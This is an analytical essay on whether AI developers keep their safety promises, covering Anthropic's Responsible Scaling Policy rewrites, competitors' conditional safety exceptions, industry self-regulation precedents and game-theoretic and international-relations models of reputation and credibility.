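Older industries offer larger samples and better measurements. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American chemical industry's trade association later required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. The programme had no explicit penalties for members that ignored them.

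King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members, which the study of the White House commitments did not do. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American law requires such plants to report the toxic chemicals they release, so the researchers did not have to rely on what companies chose to say about the programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for the plant's size and type of business.

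Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members did not improve faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from sharing a respectable label, and nobody would punish them for doing nothing beyond joining.

Responsible Care might have done some good that this comparison would miss. If the programme raised expectations for the whole industry, non-members would have improved too, and reducing pollution was only one of its aims. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied a longer period and reached an even less favourable result. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by non-members.

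Corporate targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions look more successful. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*), Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies with targets due in 2020. About 60% met their targets and 9% missed them. The other 31% stopped mentioning the target, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had met it.

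Among companies that reported a result, 87% met their targets. The rate for all companies would be 60% if every company that didn't report had failed, and 91% if they had all succeeded. The true rate seems more likely to be near the lower end, since a company that meets its target has good reason to announce it. Some companies, though, may not have reported because they merged or replaced the target with a new one.

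Companies chose these targets themselves and reported their own results, and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in the year the targets were due. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how many companies made an effort they would not have made without the targets.

The same study found that companies received better press coverage and higher environmental ratings when they announced their targets. Those that later missed them suffered no significant loss in share price, coverage or ratings, so a careless company had little reason not to set a target.

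### Which promises companies keep

The table compares these promises by how precise they were, when they were due, whether outsiders could check them, and what they cost to keep.

| Promise | Precise? | Deadline | Could outsiders check? | Likely cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | fairly | each release | yes | none; it helps sales | all 16 companies |
| Publish safety evaluations | fairly | each release | yes | moderate | 5 of 16 |
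| Publish a frontier safety framework | yes | February 2025 | yes | low | 12 of 20 by December 2025 |
| Give safety research 20% of computing power | partly | July 2027 | no | high at first | reportedly far short in 2024 |
| Apply safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex | disputed | before release | partly | possible delay | disputed |
| Cut emissions by 2020 | yes | 2020 | mainly from companies' own reports | varied | about 60% reported success |
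| Follow Responsible Care | loosely | none | pollution only | varied | no faster improvement than non-members |

The clearest pattern is that companies more often keep promises that cost them little. The best evidence comes from the two parts of the White House reporting commitment, because the same companies made both promises in the same document and outsiders could check both in the same way. All 16 companies reported capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations. The comparison is imperfect because a company with less advanced models may have had no dangerous capabilities worth testing.

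Precision and deadlines make a broken promise easier to recognise, but there is only weak evidence that they make companies keep promises. Companies choose which promises to put numbers and dates on, and they probably choose the ones they already expect to keep. That choice alone could explain the high success rate for emissions targets. xAI's limit on dishonesty was also precise, but the company avoided it by deciding that the limit didn't cover the model in question.

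Knowing whether a company kept its promise requires outside measurement, but Responsible Care suggests that measurement alone doesn't make companies keep their promises. Outsiders could measure pollution from members' plants, yet the programme had no visible benefit, perhaps because nothing happened to members who failed to improve.

These findings rest on seven promises, which differ in several ways at once, and researchers and watchdogs studied them partly because they were easy to study or already in dispute. The connection between a promise's cost and whether it was kept is the most believable because it also follows from the theory, since even a company that cares only about profit will keep a promise that costs it nothing. Expensive promises would reveal more about AI developers, but the table contains only one that was clearly expensive, and the account of how OpenAI treated it comes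 mostly from people who had left the company or would not give their names.

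## What should be inferred when a company rewrites a safety promise?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Keeping it could have cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic never paused under the policy, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise. This is hard to count as either a kept or a broken promise, because Anthropic neither kept it at a cost nor broke it while it was in force.

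### From a pledge to a set of goals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. In bold type, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if it became able to build them before it could meet the safeguards for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

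Anthropic left itself little room to blame competitors. It wrote in a footnote that if their models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It could loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. However, the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, as long as Anthropic published the change before applying it.

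Anthropic emphasised the pledge publicly. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's call for such policies, the company said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, and kept the wider wording in version 2.1 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). The exception appears in a footnote to a paragraph about amending the policy. It applies if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, on the grounds that its own models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and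 press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 safeguards whatever other companies did. It turned stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

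The rewritten policy added two kinds of publication. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. These reports also cover some models that only its own staff use. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company grades itself against but says are not hard commitments. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the danger from other developers, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

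A narrower pledge to delay remains in an appendix. It covers only models that could double the pace of AI progress, and it applies in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind.

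*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the revision of Anthropic's safety policy as a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if other developers were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other developers strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

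### Sincere when made, unattractive when due

A company can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to abandon it later. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who analysed the problem in 1977, gave the example of a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain and so plans not to build flood defences there. People build houses anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once they are built.

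Suppose a company gains 30 in goodwill by promising to pause if its safeguards fall behind. It sees a 20% chance of that happening, and a pause would cost it 100. The expected cost is 20, so the company can make the promise intending to keep it and still expect to gain 10. If its safeguards do fall behind, it already has the 30 and must choose between a pause that costs 100 and a rewritten policy that costs, say, 40 in lost trust, so it rewrites the policy. A careful company that valued the harm avoided at 50 would do the same, because pausing would still cost it a net 50, which is more than the 40 it would lose by rewriting.

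A company can rewrite a safety promise without anyone's values changing, so this differs from the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Their power shift problem makes a rewrite more likely, because a pause costs more as the business grows. Anthropic was a small company in 2023, but its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year when it rewrote its safety policy.

A company may also revise a promise because it has learned something. One test is whether it could have given the same reason when it made the promise. Anthropic's main argument in 2026 was that careless competitors would set the pace if it paused, but it already knew about competition in 2023, when it refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. Its other argument was that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, which it could not have known in 2023.

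### The argument over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, thinks the old pledge distorted the company's judgement. A finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have triggered hugely expensive safeguards or a pause of several years, so everyone involved had a reason to find that it hadn't. Rigid rules also directed effort towards the safeguards the company had named in advance, even if other work would have reduced the risk more.

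Anthropic showed some sign of the pressure Karnofsky describes two weeks before the rewrite, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. The finding may have been correct. But if Karnofsky is right about the incentives, a burdensome pledge can fail without anyone breaking it, because the company keeps finding that the conditions for a pause haven't been met. Without the pledge, the company has less to lose from an honest finding, but the finding also has fewer consequences.

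Karnofsky also argues that a lone pause would not make the world safer. Less careful developers would take the lead, and the company that paused would lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. A pause might not alarm governments either, because the evidence of risk is often too ambiguous. In biology, Anthropic (2026) could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk, but a large laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. A company that stopped work on such evidence might appear to be raising a false alarm. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted others to act. The theory of costly signals gives them some support, since few companies would give up that much income over a risk they didn't believe in. But observers would have to accept that safety was the real reason for the pause,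 and no leading developer has tried one.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended the pledge in 2023 against a critic who complained that the company hadn't made clear when it would pause. He replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the sentence in bold type. He now says he was describing where the lines were, not claiming that Anthropic could never move them. He thinks such policies could work only if governments turned them into regulation, which would have held every developer to the same limits. Since that hadn't happened, he thinks it made sense to rely on publishing information instead.

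A pledge of this kind works like a draft law, and this one had some influence. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, although safety had made little progress with the federal government. But Anthropic didn't write in 2023 that its pledge depended on regulation, which is a problem for Hubinger's defence. Someone who read the sentence in bold would not have expected the pledge to lapse if Congress did nothing.

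Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, makes the strongest complaint about how Anthropic presented the policy. He reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. He argues that if Anthropic's leaders could change the policy whenever they disliked the result, a pause always depended on whether they thought it was a good idea. He adds that the impression of a binding pledge benefited employees by quietening people who criticised them for working there.

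Habryka's account of private conversations is one person's recollection, but it fits what Anthropic told the British government and what Hubinger wrote publicly. Habryka's conclusion that the policy was no commitment at all goes a little too far. Anthropic could change the policy only publicly and with its board's approval, and doing so brought bad headlines and angered some of its supporters. Anthropic had tied its hands by putting its reputation at stake, but that constraint was too weak to outweigh the cost of a long pause.

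Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that Anthropic was not going to keep the pledge and thanks it for admitting this in advance. "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later," he writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He still wants the company to face consequences, because people had relied on the pledge and its withdrawal makes it harder for developers and governments to trust each other's promises. If a good explanation were enough to avoid those consequences, companies could make promises freely and explain later why they broke them.

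Mowshowitz also sees a pattern: many people had earlier understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and when it did, they were told it had never promised not to. He has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. The partial training pauses of summer 2026 were probably too short to count.

These writers disagree more about what Anthropic owes for abandoning its old policy than about the decision itself. Habryka calls the policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models, but not because of a pledge it made by mistake.

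### Breach, revision, exception and correction

Critics of version 3.0 often run together four different events.

| What the company does | What it implies about honesty | What it implies about future restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Breach: acts against a promise still in force | bad, and much worse if the company hides it | bad, depending on how much the broken rule mattered |
| Open revision: changes the promise before acting | good if the company explains the change plainly | the company will probably revise again under similar pressure |
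| Written exception: uses a way out that it had published | good if the conditions really hold | what a careful reader already expected |
| Correction: admits that people believed something untrue | bad for the time it let them believe it, better afterwards | the company is the same, but observers had expected too much |

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed small breaches of its own safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area it hadn't designed the tests to provide the safety margin it had promised. Reporting this voluntarily is a sign of honesty. The new version of the policy, published the same day, extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, including that the short interval had led to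 rushed work, but it had still responded to two of its lapses by relaxing the rules.

The timing of a revision also matters, because a promise provides little restraint if the company weakens it just before it must be kept. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained a model that required ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, though it described two higher danger thresholds. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic published both changes, so neither was a secret breach.

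Google also revised a promise openly, though less candidly. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list. Two executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Google disclosed the change in a note at the top of its 2018 announcement, but left journalists to point out that the ban on weapons had gone. The new principles, which refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, are much harder to check than a promise not to build weapons.

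Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons is a clear example of time inconsistency. The pledge helped to calm a staff revolt, and Google had already gained that benefit by the time it removed the pledge in 2025. The removal shows that Google no longer wanted to rule out building weapons, but it doesn't show that Google was building them.

Version 3.0 openly revised the policy and corrected the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. Anthropic broke no written rule by adopting it, because it followed its own amendment procedure and no pause was due. But if employees had promised that the company wouldn't change the policy to avoid a pause, the rewrite broke their promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, and Williams and Freund find that it failed to correct it. Version 3.0 did so only after more than two years, during which people had relied partly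 on that impression when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it.

The rewrite can be weak evidence that Anthropic is careless and strong evidence that it won't keep its promises once they become hard to keep. To use invented figures, suppose that 60% of careful companies in its position would have dropped the pledge, and 90% of careless ones. The likelihood ratio is two-thirds, so an observer who gave Anthropic a 30% chance of being careful should now lower that to 22%. The same observer might have thought in 2023 that Anthropic had an even chance of pausing if its safeguards fell behind, and might now put that chance at 10%.

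The first of those inferences is weak because developers facing the same pressure commonly dropped the pledge. The AI Safety Index marked down four leading developers for weakening their pledges to pause. Anthropic can also still pause without a pledge, as it made explicit in version 3.1. Six weeks after the rewrite, it withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

The new promises may change too. By 8 July Anthropic had reached version 3.4, the fourth revision in less than five months. Revisions don't always weaken the promises, though. In April the company gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

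### Exceptions for rivals' conduct

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI added an exception of this kind to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

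| Policy | What loosens the company's obligations | If evidence about rivals is unclear | What the company must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | a rival passes or nears a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | not specified | acknowledge the overall risk and lobby for regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | a careless rival has, or will soon have, a comparable model | no duty to delay | keep ASL-3 safeguards and publish Risk Reports |
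| OpenAI, April 2025 | a rival builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | safeguards stay in place | announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | others don't adopt similar measures | not specified | nothing specific |

The policies differ most when evidence about competitors is unclear, because OpenAI must then keep its safeguards in place while Anthropic is free to continue. OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that a rival has gone ahead before it can relax anything. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes in the same appendix that "in many cases, we will not have enough information" to know which situation applies.

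OpenAI's exception has the strictest written conditions of the four, but OpenAI decides whether they are met. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards. If every developer adopted the same clause, the others could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

Such exceptions also give a company a reason to think badly of its competitors. Williams and Freund argue similarly that if Anthropic had kept its pledge and relied on the old escape clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. This is one reason they prefer that a company openly abandon a pledge rather than formally keep it and use a footnote to avoid it.

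### Are conditional promises more credible?

The argument for conditional promises is that a company is more likely to keep a promise that costs less. In the earlier example, a pause costs the company 100. Suppose 70 of that comes from losing customers and staff to competitors that carry on, and rewriting the policy costs 40. The company will then rewrite an unconditional pledge rather than pause. If the pledge requires a pause only when competitors pause too, the cost falls to 30 and the company will keep it. Several companies with such pledges could also make it easier for one another to pause, because none would have to fear being the only one to stop.

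The reply is that a pledge that lapses if any competitor lacks comparable safeguards will nearly always lapse. Suppose a company has five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having comparable safeguards. The chance that all five have them is about 33%, so the pledge would lapse two times out of three. The actual odds may be worse, since Mistral and Z.ai still had no safety framework in June 2026.

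Most of these exceptions apply only if a careless competitor has, or will soon have, an equally dangerous model. A conditional pledge can therefore bind the first company to build such a model for as long as it stays ahead. Its lead might last a few months, which is enough time to repair some software or finish some tests, but probably not to build defences against a hostile state.

Whether a conditional or an unconditional pledge produces more restraint depends on how often the conditional pledge's exception applies. If a company has a 10% chance of keeping an unconditional pledge to pause, and a 90% chance of keeping a conditional one while it is in force, the conditional pledge produces more pauses as long as it is in force in more than about 11% of the cases that call for one. If it were in force in 33% of those cases, the company would pause in about 30% of them. If it were in force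 in only 5%, the company would pause in 4.5%, compared with 10% under the unconditional pledge.

The record supports the first half of the argument better than the second. Google's unconditional pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years. Anthropic added the broader exception to its nearly unconditional pledge to pause after 13 months, and withdrew the pledge 16 months after that. There is no comparable record of developers keeping conditional pledges to pause when they became burdensome, so the 90% in the example is only a guess.

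A conditional pledge is also a weak signal, even from a company that would keep it, because a careless company loses almost nothing by signing the same pledge if it expects a rival's actions to release it.

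## How should a track record be weighed against stated intentions?

Outsiders who hear a company's new safety promise usually also know how it acted on earlier ones. They can combine the two pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios. A long list of kept promises can be weaker evidence than a single decision, depending on how much the company gave up to keep them.

### Ten cheap promises and an expensive one

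Suppose an observer gives a company a 30% chance of being careful. The company makes ten promises that are easy to keep, such as describing what each new product can do, and keeps them all. Careful companies keep such promises 98% of the time and careless ones 90%. Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 are careful, and about 245 of those keep all ten promises. The other 700 are careless, and about 244 of those also keep all ten. The observer should now think there is about a 50% chance that the company is careful.

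Then an expensive promise falls due, perhaps to hold back a profitable product until it passes a test. Careful companies keep promises like this 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. If the company keeps it, the estimate rises from 50% to about 80%. If the company breaks it, the estimate falls to about 20%, lower than before it had kept any promises. Each cheap promise it kept multiplied the odds by only 1.09, while the expensive one multiplies or divides them by 4. The company would have to keep about 16 cheap promises to gain as much trust as it would from keeping the expensive one.

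When a promise is easy to keep, breaking it is much more informative than keeping it. A careless company breaks 10% of such promises and a careful one only 2%, so a single breach divides the odds that the company is careful by 5. If the company had kept nine of these promises and broken one, the estimated probability that it is careful would have dropped to about 16%. Some breaches result from confusion, though. If careful companies broke 5% of these promises that way, a breach would only halve the odds.

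The example assumes that the promises are independent evidence, that the observer knows the rates, and that the company's type stays the same. The table shows how the estimates change if the promises aren't independent or the rates are wrong.

| Version of the example | After ten cheap promises | Expensive promise kept | Expensive promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 50% | 80% | 20% |
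| The ten cheap promises are worth only one | 32% | 65% | 10% |
| Careless companies keep the expensive promise 50% of the time | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| Careful companies keep it 50% of the time, careless ones 10% | 50% | 83% | 36% |

Ten kept promises may be little better evidence about a developer's intentions than one if the same compliance department handled them all, because whatever made it keep one promise probably made it keep the others. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how often careful developers keep their promises compared with careless ones. Researchers have counted how many promises AI developers keep, but they can't count separately for each group because nobody can sort the developers into the two.

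In the last row, the promise is so expensive to keep that even careful companies often abandon it, so breaking it lowers the estimate less. *How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) makes a similar point about military alliances. A past violation helps predict whether a state will be a reliable ally only if unreliable allies are more likely than reliable ones to commit such violations.

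A company's type can also change while nobody is testing it. Suppose new managers have a 10% chance of taking over each year, and 30% of new managers are careful. An 80% estimate that the company is careful would then fall to about 60% after five years without another test.

### Why a careless company keeps its promises

The example treats the behaviour of careless companies as a fixed habit. A real careless company can decide case by case, and may imitate a careful one by keeping a promise now so that outsiders trust it later. Two papers published side by side in 1982 worked out how long such imitation lasts. Both study a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. When a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war, which costs it more.

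If everyone knows that a price war costs the store more than sharing the market, its threats to fight aren't credible. It will share the last market, because it has no later rivals to deter. Rivals in the town before can predict this, so the threat fails there too, and so on back to the first town. The same thing happens in Klein and Leffler's model when everyone knows which period is the firm's last. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight. This gives a "weak" store, which prefers to share, a reason to imitate a strong one.

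In one of their examples, competitors begin with a 10% belief that the store is strong. They will enter a town only if they think the store is at least as likely to share as to fight. While more than four towns remain, a weak store would fight any newcomer, so nobody enters and the belief stays at 10%. With three towns left, a competitor enters, and a weak store fights only one time in three. If the store fights, the belief rises to 25%. If it fights in the next town too, the belief reaches 50%. In the last town, a weak store always shares. Even if competitors start with only a 0.1% belief that the store is strong, the bluff keeps them out while more than ten towns remain.

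The store's decision to fight a competitor corresponds to a company keeping an expensive promise. As long as a company expects to rely on its reputation many more times, it will keep such promises just as reliably if it is careless as if it is careful. Each kept promise then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a hundred of them would not change an observer's estimate. The store also never has to fight in the early towns, because no competitor challenges it, and a company can similarly have a good reputation because nothing has tested it. Anthropic's pledge to pause, for example, went unbroken for more than two years because the conditions for a pause were never met.

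Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same pattern when competitors had a different doubt, that the store might follow a simple rule, such as always fighting, instead of working out what pays. The store will spend more on its reputation if it expects more occasions to use it and cares more about future profits. If competitors had no doubts about the store, its past behaviour would not help them predict what it would do next.

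In both models, the stakes are the same in every town, and imitation ends because few towns remain. A company may instead stop imitating because a single opportunity is too valuable to pass up. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone whose motives are uncertain and who earns trust by being reliable, and works out when that person gains by exploiting the trust.

Suppose losing outsiders' trust would cost a careless company 100, and a careful company would give up as much as 300 to avoid doing harm. Both will keep any promise that costs 60, so a record of fifty such promises doesn't help outsiders tell them apart. A promise that costs 400 doesn't help either, because both will break it. Outsiders can distinguish the companies only by a promise that costs between 100 and 300, which the careful company will keep and the careless one will break.

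A clean record is therefore weakest as evidence of how a company will behave when the stakes are highest, which is where outsiders most want evidence. It is much more reliable for routine matters. Someone who only wants to know whether a company will publish its next safety report on time can rely on the record without knowing why the earlier reports were punctual.

### Do past actions predict resolve?

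Political scientists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether a state that backs down in one dispute loses credibility in the next. During the Cold War, many American leaders assumed it did. President Truman defended the intervention in Korea by warning that a failure to respond would invite aggression elsewhere.

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, studied how German leaders judged British and French threats in the crises of the 1930s. The leaders believed the threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. Press found that they did not base these judgements on whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. His 2005 book *Calculating Credibility* argues more generally that a threat is credible if the state making it has the power to carry it out and an important interest in doing so.

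Jonathan Mercer raised a different doubt in 1996, arguing that a reputation depends on how observers explain what they saw (summarised in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, *Revisiting Reputation*, 2015). Adversaries attribute a retreat to circumstances but a firm stand to character, so a state can earn a reputation among them for toughness but not for weakness. If people judge companies the same way, those who want safety will attribute a company's good conduct to outside pressure and its lapses to its character.

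Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think that past actions matter. They used a data set of 2,332 military disputes and incidents between 1816 and 2001, and counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force. A state that had yielded the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that hadn't yielded for ten years, even after the researchers allowed for how often each state got into disputes. A state that hadn't fought and won in ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had done so the year before. Bystanders reacted too, since the risk of a challenge still rose by about 60% when the researchers left out the opponent to whom the state had yielded.

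They also argue that Press found so little because past conduct influences what observers think a state's interests are, and observers have usually formed that opinion before a crisis begins. During the crisis they talk about new information, such as troop movements. In 1982, for instance, Argentina's foreign minister expected Britain not to fight for the Falkland Islands because it had given way over Suez in 1956 and more recently over Rhodesia. Argentina invaded and Britain went to war. The case supports the claim that leaders use past conduct to make predictions, though this prediction was wrong.

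Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected in War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's study measured who won and who lost, not what anyone thought of a state's resolve. A state that is good at winning may deter challengers for that reason alone. The objection has some force, although the study did adjust for differences in national power.

She also distinguishes willingness to start a fight from willingness to accept losses in it. By her count, the United States carried out every threat of force it made in a crisis between 1945 and 2007. But since the end of the Cold War, most such threats have failed, which she attributes to doubts that the country would accept heavy losses.

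*Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* reviews newer books on the subject. It describes them as a step towards agreement that reputation matters, and discusses the conditions under which it matters most.

One of those conditions seems to be that the old case resembles the new one, and this finding carries over best to companies. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, a state that had yielded over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over something else had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. A developer's record on testing its models is probably a fair guide to how it will handle the next test, but a poor guide to which military contracts it will accept.

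Pfundstein Chamberlain's distinction also applies here. OpenAI's two main training pauses in 2026 were evidence that it would start a pause, but they lasted two weeks and 11 days, so they were weak evidence that it would keep one going for a year.

Press's advice to look at power and interests also applies to companies. Outsiders can often see much of what a company would gain by breaking its word now. For example, they may know that a competitor has just released a better model. They can use the company's record to estimate how much it values safety, and its current situation to estimate what it will have to give up for safety.

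The comparison with states has limits. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had far more cases than AI developers can provide. They also measured whether challengers responded to a state's past behaviour, whereas someone assessing a company wants to know whether past behaviour predicts future behaviour.

### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis suggested looking for evidence that an actor can't easily control. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), he distinguished signals from indices. Snyder explains in the profile *Robert Jervis* that signals in this sense are statements of intent that an actor can make "on the cheap", while indices are too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake.

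Snyder treats Jervis's distinction between signals and indices as an early version of the one between cheap talk and costly signals. But a company sends a costly signal to convince somebody, whereas an index exists whether or not anybody is looking. A promise to put safety first is a signal in Jervis's sense, and the number of people a company pays to work on safety is an index.

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, whose article Mint republished, tried to find out how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to provide figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people who worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, or about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

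Glass.ai's estimate could be too high, because it included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows, and outsiders who report flaws for a reward. It could also be too low, because it would have missed employees whose public profiles don't mention safety. Even if it missed half of the safety staff, the true share would be under 7%.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low, and again gave none of their own. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic argued that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. The objection is reasonable, since an engineer who builds monitoring tools for a product may do more for safety than someone with "safety" in their job title. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim,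 and a careless company could make the same one.

The columnist took the companies' silence as a hint that safety might not be the priority they claim. That inference seems too strong. None of the four companies supplied figures, so we can't use their silence to tell a careful company from a careless one.

Headcount is also an imperfect measure of what a team achieves. According to the same article, a core team of roughly a dozen people, at a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein research behind Google DeepMind's share of a Nobel Prize. A safety team's power to stop a release may matter more than its size.

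Comparisons made with the same method are more informative than the 3.4% on its own, because some of the errors cancel out. Anthropic had 32% of the safety staff that Glass.ai found. If it has less than 32% of the four companies' employees, it devotes a larger share of its workforce to safety than the other three combined. A second count in 2027 would show whether any of the shares had changed.

Companies can manipulate an index once they know people use it. If investors began to rank AI developers by safety staff, a careless developer could improve its ranking by changing some job titles. Resignations are harder to stage. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He knew far more about the company than Glass.ai could learn from LinkedIn, but people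 who resign are likely to be more critical than those who stay.

### When to believe a statement

Stated intentions deserve more weight when a careless company would have been unlikely to state them. One example is a promise that names three tests and a date for publishing the results, because it is so specific that everyone would notice if the company broke it.

Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* found, using survey experiments and archives, that national leaders' statements create expectations, and that leaders who then act less firmly than people expected badly damage their reputations. Companies may face a milder penalty, judging by how little happened to those that missed their emissions targets.

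A statement against the speaker's own interest also deserves weight. When Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it could not commit to the strongest safeguards on its own, it disappointed many of its supporters. The company had little reason to write this if it firmly intended to adopt those safeguards alone, so observers should believe this statement more readily than they believed the original pledge.

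Some statements only appear to go against a company's interest. For example, a warning that a new model is dangerous also advertises the model. Modest promises benefit the company too, because it is less likely to break them.

A company's record can become less informative when its leaders or incentives change, and its current statements then carry more weight. Political scientists disagree about how much a change of leader matters. Lupton found that leaders earn personal reputations, separate from those of their predecessors and their countries. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, however, a state that had backed down was about as likely to be challenged after the responsible leader left office as before. Both findings could be true if a state's conduct depends partly on its leader and partly on circumstances that outlast that leader. Companies are similar, since a new chief executive inherits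 the same investors and competitors.

When a company's track record is out of date, an observer should move back towards their original estimate that the company is careful, but not fully believe its new promise. Suppose broken promises had lowered that estimate from 30% to 20%, and a new chief executive has an even chance of changing how the company behaves. The estimate then returns only to 25%. If she makes a specific pledge that a careful company is three times as likely to make as a careless one, it rises to 50%. The same pledge from her predecessor would have raised it from 20% to 43%, so the change of leader matters less than the quality of the pledge.

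The power shift problem also makes good records less informative over time. A company with a bad record can become credible if a new law makes the next breach more expensive than compliance.

### How to keep the record

People who judge a promise once the outcome is known can usually find a reading that suits them. Yarhi-Milo has argued that observers' biases and the interests of their organisations influence which indicators of an adversary's intentions they find credible. Political leaders and intelligence agencies can therefore draw different conclusions about the same state. Admirers and critics of an AI developer have the same problem, and the best protection is to write down the criteria for judging its promises before anyone knows the outcome.

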